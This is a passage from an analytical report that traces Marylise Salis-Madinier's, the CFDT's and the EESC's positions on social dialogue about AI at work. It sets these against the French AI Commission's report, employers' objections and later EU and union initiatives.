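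Some of its demands were more specific than the Commission's. It proposed that all elected staff representatives earn a certificate in basic digital skills by the end of their term, whereas the Commission set no target for training the social partners. It also wanted employers to explain the criteria behind an algorithm's decisions in understandable terms, without having to reveal the code. People should always be able to appeal to a human, it said.

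Salis-Madinier's guide to AI at the workplace, an English summary of her French book, very probably predates the Commission, since it refers to 2021 data and has a chapter on work during Covid-19. Its recommendations include social dialogue before any new technology is introduced, an assessment of the jobs affected and the training needed, and training in AI for the social partners. These correspond closely to the Commission's Recommendations 2, 3 and 7. In her introduction, she complained that the pandemic had let technology transform working life with barely any democratic debate. The language of "co-constructing" AI strategies with the social partners also appears in the guide, but in the preface by Cécile Dejoux, a professor at the Cnam in Paris.

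Her guide and the Commission's report emphasise different aspects of the draft EU regulation on AI. One of her headings describes the draft as having "poor workplace references", while the Commission cited it as a source of strict obligations for recruitment software.

The resemblance is poor evidence that Salis-Madinier wrote the Commission's pages, because the ideas were already widely shared. European employers and unions had signed a framework agreement on digitalisation in 2020, which included a method for working out changes jointly and in repeated steps. The CFDT sat on the committee that drafted the agreement, and the Commission cited it. The Commission also cited a 2021 report by a panel under the economists Olivier Blanchard and Jean Tirole to support the importance of involving everyone affected. Any of the Commission's members or rapporteurs could have drawn on these texts.

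### What came of it

In May 2024 President Macron called for dialogue on AI in companies, in sectors and nationally. Eighteen months later, Anact reported that there was still no national cross-industry agreement on digital change or AI. It said that employers did not necessarily inform or consult works councils about it, and that systematic negotiation was rarer still. Anact had supported seven projects on the subject, but it gave no count of companies, so its assessment cannot show whether dialogue had become more common since the Commission's report.

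Besides managers' reluctance, Anact pointed to works councils, which have overfull agendas and too few resources, and often don't use their right to call in an expert when an employer introduces new technology. Anact also mentioned the resources that the Commission had recommended for social dialogue, even though the Commission had estimated that this recommendation would cost nothing.

One exception, which Anact pointed to, was an agreement on digital change between the unions and UDES, which represents employers in the social economy, such as associations and cooperatives. Another was Dial-IA, a project run by Ires, a research institute whose members are trade unions. The project's partners were two confederations, the CFDT and the CFE-CGC, and branches of two others, the CGT and FO. Dial-IA brought together about 80 people, four-fifths of them from the union world, and held five workshops.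 They produced a manifesto, an introductory guide, a handbook on method and a draft framework agreement that negotiators could use as a starting point.

Dial-IA's manifesto, *Pour un dialogue social au service des bons usages de l’IA*, fills some of the gaps in the Commission's proposals. Its signatories wanted dialogue before, during and after a system is introduced, with the option of going back. They also wanted labour and capital to share the productivity gains fairly, and workers' representatives to join discussions with suppliers, who often know more about the system than the employer does. They agreed with the Commission that legal tools exist and go unused. They added that the EU's data protection regulation expressly allows collective agreements on employees' data, but that nothing encourages employers and unions to reach them.

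Dial-IA, however, predates the Commission's report, which cited the project as an example. It continued a European project that had begun in 2021.

The main obstacle to a national agreement was disagreement between unions and employers, which was clear at a Labour Ministry conference on 11 February 2025 described by Anact. Five union confederations, including the CFDT, all called for negotiations. Medef, the largest employers' organisation, saw value in dialogue but was wary of anything like joint management. The CPME, which represents small and medium-sized companies, would accept an agreement on method if it imposed no rules, because it considered existing labour law sufficient. U2P, which represents craft businesses and the professions, preferred talks sector by sector. Employers could therefore endorse the Commission's call for dialogue and its confidence in existing law without agreeing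 to what the unions wanted.

Disputes have continued over rights much more basic than co-construction. On 30 September 2026, the union CFE-CGC lodged a formal warning of a labour dispute at RATP, the Paris transport operator, accusing management of failing to consult elected representatives about AI (ActuIA, *IA à la RATP*, 2026).

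## What Salis-Madinier and the CFDT said about the report

Salis-Madinier has said little in public about the Commission's report. Her only known direct comment came at a French Treasury seminar on AI and employment on 21 May 2024, ten weeks after the Commission delivered the report. In 2025 she spoke and wrote about AI at work more generally. The bluntest criticism of the report came from the CFDT, in a statement signed by another official.

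### The Treasury seminar of May 2024

The organisers billed her as a member of the Commission. *Intelligence artificielle et emploi* (2024), the Direction générale du Trésor's five-page summary of the event, paraphrases her remarks. She relayed the report's points that AI's effects on employment differ between sectors and kinds of job, and that building AI tools together with employees is essential for trust. She then asked who would get the productivity gains, and mentioned shorter working hours and "value sharing", the French term for profit-sharing and similar payments to employees.

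In the summary she neither defends nor attacks the forecast that AI would be good for employment overall. This is little evidence of her view, because the organisers had asked her to talk about working conditions and collective bargaining, and had given growth and employment to two economists.

The slides that Antonin, Loiseau and colleagues (2024) showed at the seminar, also titled *Intelligence artificielle et emploi*, contain more of her argument. Her list of benefits and harms resembled the Commission's and included faster learning for new recruits and skills that go out of date sooner. According to one slide, generative AI can do a junior consultant's work while making senior consultants more productive. The seminar took place more than two years before Bergeaud and his co-authors reported the fall in permanent hires of young people.

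Her conclusion was close to the Commission's, and both used the word "cornerstone", but she was more specific about what employers should do. She proposed requiring them to give detailed information on how they use AI and what data they collect, and including clauses on AI in company agreements. She cited two foreign examples. At the German railway company Deutsche Bahn, a 2016 agreement with the union EVG requires the employer to assess the impact of digital tools periodically and submit the results to workers' representatives. The insurer Zurich and a British union agreed on a plan to retrain staff when the company automates work, with the aim of keeping all of them. The Deutsche Bahn agreement is one way to continue dialogue after a system's launch, a problem the Commission left open. But Deutsche Bahn has some 150,000 employees and an established union, and a small company without a union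 could hardly copy the agreement.

### The CFDT's statement of 13 March 2024

The CFDT had responded with a statement on the day the Commission handed over the report. Luc Mathieu, a national secretary of the confederation, signed it. The statement does not mention Salis-Madinier, who was a national secretary at CFDT Cadres.

Mathieu welcomed the recommendations on social dialogue and on training for all workers. He also supported investment in evaluating algorithms and more transparency about AI's environmental impact, and wanted the measures protecting workers to take effect without delay. But he called the report "excessively optimistic" about AI's impact on employment and wrote that it offered no solution for workers in occupations exposed to automation.

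The first charge is hard to test because he gave no forecast of his own, though the hiring data of 2026 at least do not show AI adding to employment. The second is slightly overstated, since the Commission made proposals on training. But a 55-year-old bookkeeper who loses her job also needs an income while she retrains, and perhaps afterwards if nobody hires her.

The CFDT proposed an "employment transition insurance" for workers exposed to digital and ecological change. The Commission proposed nothing similar. The insurance would address workers who might lose out even if the overall effect on jobs nationally is favourable. But Mathieu did not say who would pay for it, how much it would provide or what would trigger a claim, and the trigger is the difficult part. If workers could claim only after losing their jobs, the scheme would overlap with unemployment insurance. If exposure to automation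 were enough, the cost would depend heavily on whether the insurer used the ILO's estimate of exposure or the IMF's much higher one.

Mathieu also called for reflection on how to share the gains from AI within companies, along the AI value chain (from chip makers and model developers to the businesses that use AI) and in society. The Commission had mentioned this only in a passing remark about shorter working hours. Sharing the gains is the one remedy that Salis-Madinier is known to have raised in connection with the report, at the Treasury seminar. How the gains are shared also affects the employment forecast, because the productivity effect weakens if companies keep them as profit. Higher pay could support demand, and shorter hours could spread the remaining work among more people, though either could also raise costs if productivity grew less than expected.

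The Commission and the CFDT had different priorities on health data. Mathieu wrote that privacy was not negotiable and that access to sensitive data required a strict, transparent and democratic framework with proper controls. The Commission wanted to drop certain prior authorisations so that researchers and companies could use health data sooner. The two positions are compatible in principle, because a regulator can inspect projects after they start and punish abuses. However, checking projects beforehand can prevent leaks, which later penalties cannot undo.

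The last remedy concerned the €25 billion of public investment, which Mathieu described as "announced" although the Commission had only recommended it. He wanted the spending to be conditional on respect for the general interest, and wanted public authorities, AI companies and workers' representatives to settle the social and environmental criteria for responsible AI through dialogue. The Commission partly met this demand on the environment by calling for transparency, but a company could publish a large carbon footprint and still keep its subsidy. On the social side, the Commission set out what the state should fund but did not make the money depend on how recipients treat their staff.

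Nine months later, the confederation was still dissatisfied with the part of the report it liked best. In a December paper, CFDT (2024) noted that more and more company agreements mentioned AI's effects on jobs and skills, but that there were still too few given how widely employers were deploying the technology.

### The European opinion on "pro-worker AI"

Salis-Madinier had a better opportunity to turn her views into proposals as rapporteur for the EESC's opinion on pro-worker AI, which the committee adopted on 22 January 2025. The opinion began as a Workers' Group proposal on unions' role in preventing AI's negative effects. The committee later merged it with a request from the Polish presidency of the EU Council for an opinion on AI's potential and risks.

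Its central demand, in the summary on the EESC's *Pro-worker AI* page, is "enforced social dialogue" on the basis of a new EU legal instrument. The instrument would, among other things:

- give practical effect to Article 88 of the EU's data protection regulation, the provision on employees' data;
- extend to all workers the protections against algorithmic management in the 2024 directive on platform work, which covers people who get their work through apps such as those for food delivery;
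- strengthen the duty to inform and consult workers when an employer introduces a "high-risk" AI system, a category in the EU's AI Act that includes many tools for recruiting, promoting and monitoring staff;
- give workers' representatives the employer's assessment of the risks to personal data;
- require providers to assess a high-risk system's impact on fundamental rights before anyone deploys it.

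So the committee used its opinion to ask for new law where the Commission had found existing law sufficient "for the moment". The Commission was writing about France, where works councils already have a right to be consulted on new technologies, while the committee was writing for 27 countries, some with weaker rules. But several of the committee's demands would add to workers' rights in France too, particularly the extension of the platform rules.

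An EESC opinion represents the whole committee, and its rapporteur needs a majority to pass it, so some of the demands may not be Salis-Madinier's own. She did defend the main demand in person. According to the EESC, she argued that legislators should close loopholes in current law to make social dialogue easier and keep national rules from diverging.

She had probably not changed her mind since the Commission. The "majority consensus" behind its report did not commit each member to every sentence, and in her earlier guide she had already complained that the draft AI Act offered little for the workplace. The EU adopted the final Act on the day of the Treasury seminar, where the law professor Grégoire Loiseau called it rather poor at protecting workers, although he thought that French labour law already had the necessary tools.

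### The employers' counter-text

Twenty-two members proposed replacing the entire opinion with their own text. In their amendment (Ardhe, Blijlevens and colleagues, 2025, in *Une intelligence artificielle au service des travailleurs*), they accept that AI raises fears of stress, surveillance and lost autonomy, and they call social dialogue essential. The dispute was over whether the law should require more social dialogue.

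The employers argued that existing law was complete and sufficient. They counted 116 legislative acts in the EU's digital strategy, and pointed to rules on data protection, safety at work and consultation as well as the AI Act. They wrote that changing the framework before it was fully implemented would put off investors and contradict the EU's promise to cut reporting requirements by 25%. In their view, Europe could not risk this because it was already behind. Output per hour had risen by 0.9% in the euro area between the pandemic and mid-2024, against 6.7% in the United States. They objected especially to using the platform directive as a model, since it was written for a particular kind of business.

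The argument about timing is sound for the AI Act, because most of its duties for high-risk systems did not yet apply and nobody could know how well they would work. It is weaker for older rules such as Article 88, which has applied since 2018. That article only permits collective agreements on data, so waiting longer will not by itself make employers negotiate. The number of acts also does not show that they cover the problem, since many of the 116 have little to do with employment.

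The employers also cited an OECD survey in which about 80% of AI users in finance and manufacturing said that AI had improved their performance, while 8% said it had made it worse. But the OECD economist Angelica Salvi Del Pero had presented results from an OECD survey at the Treasury seminar and added that workers managed by algorithms seem to benefit less than others who use AI. The amendment leaves out this qualification, which concerns the workers whom the extended platform rules would protect.

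The committee rejected the employers' counter-text by 136 votes to 112, with 11 abstentions, and adopted the opinion by 142 to 103, with 14 abstentions. Because the counter-text won more than a quarter of the votes, the committee appended it to the opinion. Citing the opinion simply as the view of "European civil society" leaves out that 43% of those voting preferred a text that rejected the opinion's main demand.

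The opinion's influence is hard to establish. On 23 January, Roxana Mînzatu, the European Commission's executive vice-president for social rights, told the committee that she was determined to push for new legislation on AI at work, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence at work*. But her mission letter, which the employers had quoted, already provided for an initiative on algorithmic management, so the plan cannot have originated with the opinion. *Fostering AI resilience in the EU labour market*, published in March 2026, describes a forthcoming Quality Jobs Act whose roadmap concentrates on enforcing existing protections and limits new action to "targeted complementary measures". This is more cautious than Mînzatu's statement and closer to the employers' position than to the opinion's.

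### From platforms to ordinary workplaces

On 7 February 2025, shortly before the Paris AI summit, Salis-Madinier spoke at a civil-society event on AI. In *IA : la voie citoyenne*, the Conseil national du numérique's published record of the event, the organisers summarise her contribution as a warning about the "uberisation" of a growing number of jobs, which usually means replacing secure employment with insecure platform work. Her point in the transcript is somewhat different. She argued that algorithmic management is spreading from platforms to companies with ordinary employees, who therefore need the same rights to transparency as platform workers.

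A speaker from the CNIL had just cited the fine against Amazon as proof that the law works, much as the French Artificial Intelligence Commission had done. Salis-Madinier replied that data protection law applies differently at work, because an employee who depends on the employer cannot freely consent to the use of her data. She said that European rules exist but do not always suit the workplace. Of her own recorded remarks, these differ most clearly from the report's confidence in existing law, although she did not mention the report. She also described unions as a counterweight, without which the benefits of new technology had often failed to reach workers.

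Three days later, at an event alongside the summit, she said that "the impact of AI on jobs is not predetermined", according to the EESC. She developed the idea in an article for a 2025 special issue on AI from Horizons, the party of the former prime minister Édouard Philippe. She wrote that the effects on employment would depend largely on companies' strategies, public policy and collective bargaining, and that governments should encourage companies to invest in AI that strengthens people's abilities rather than replacing them. She thought jobs held mostly by women, such as secretarial work, accounting and telesales, were particularly vulnerable. The article does not discuss the Commission's report, and her seat on the Commission appears only in the biographical note.

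In an interview in the same issue, Philippe Aghion repeated his favourable reading of the company data. He said a job was at risk only if it was exposed to AI, consisted mainly of replaceable tasks and was in an area such as administration. Few jobs met all three conditions yet, he said, but more would in the longer term. He again recommended training and flexicurity, along with better education. He did not directly contradict Salis-Madinier, but his measures help people adapt to what companies decide, whereas she wanted workers to have a say in the decision.

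One of her examples shows why that matters even if nobody loses a job. A bank gives its sales staff an AI assistant that collects data on customers from the web and social networks, builds a psychological profile of each, and advises the employee on which arguments and tone to use. The employee keeps the job but loses much of the judgement that made it skilled. This change would not show up in employment forecasts, and transition insurance would not compensate for it.

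### The CFDT's 2026 resolution

The CFDT took its demands on AI to its congress in Bordeaux. The congress was in session on 24 June 2026, the date of the CFDT's *Réponse aux interventions des syndicats sur le Rapport d’activité* (2026), a speech replying to delegates. *Numérique et intelligence artificielle* (2026), a CFDT briefing sheet from February, describes the resolution as it stood before the congress. Delegates may have amended it since.

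In that version the confederation calls itself "techno-lucid", neither hostile to technology nor uncritically enthusiastic about it. It wants to work with the European Trade Union Confederation towards a European directive on algorithmic systems at work, and it wants a national cross-industry agreement on digital technology and AI. It says employers should limit algorithmic management by studying how people actually do their work and by using indicators of collective as well as individual results. It also says companies that use AI should publish its environmental footprint. A newer demand is for a public-health inquiry into how generative AI affects mental health and "cognitive freedoms".

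The sheet puts more emphasis on binding rules and less on the Commission's recommendations than Mathieu's 2024 statement did. Its demand for a directive closely resembles the EESC's call for a legal instrument. The sheet omits transition insurance and the sharing of gains, but the CFDT may not have dropped them, because the resolution covers much more than AI and may deal with them under other headings. It also includes a call for company and sector agreements to plan for changes in jobs and skills, which would help workers before a dismissal rather than after it.

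No 2026 statement by Salis-Madinier on the report or the resolution has been found. The EESC has since adopted an opinion on job quality that also calls for worker involvement in AI, but its rapporteur was Nicoletta Merlo.
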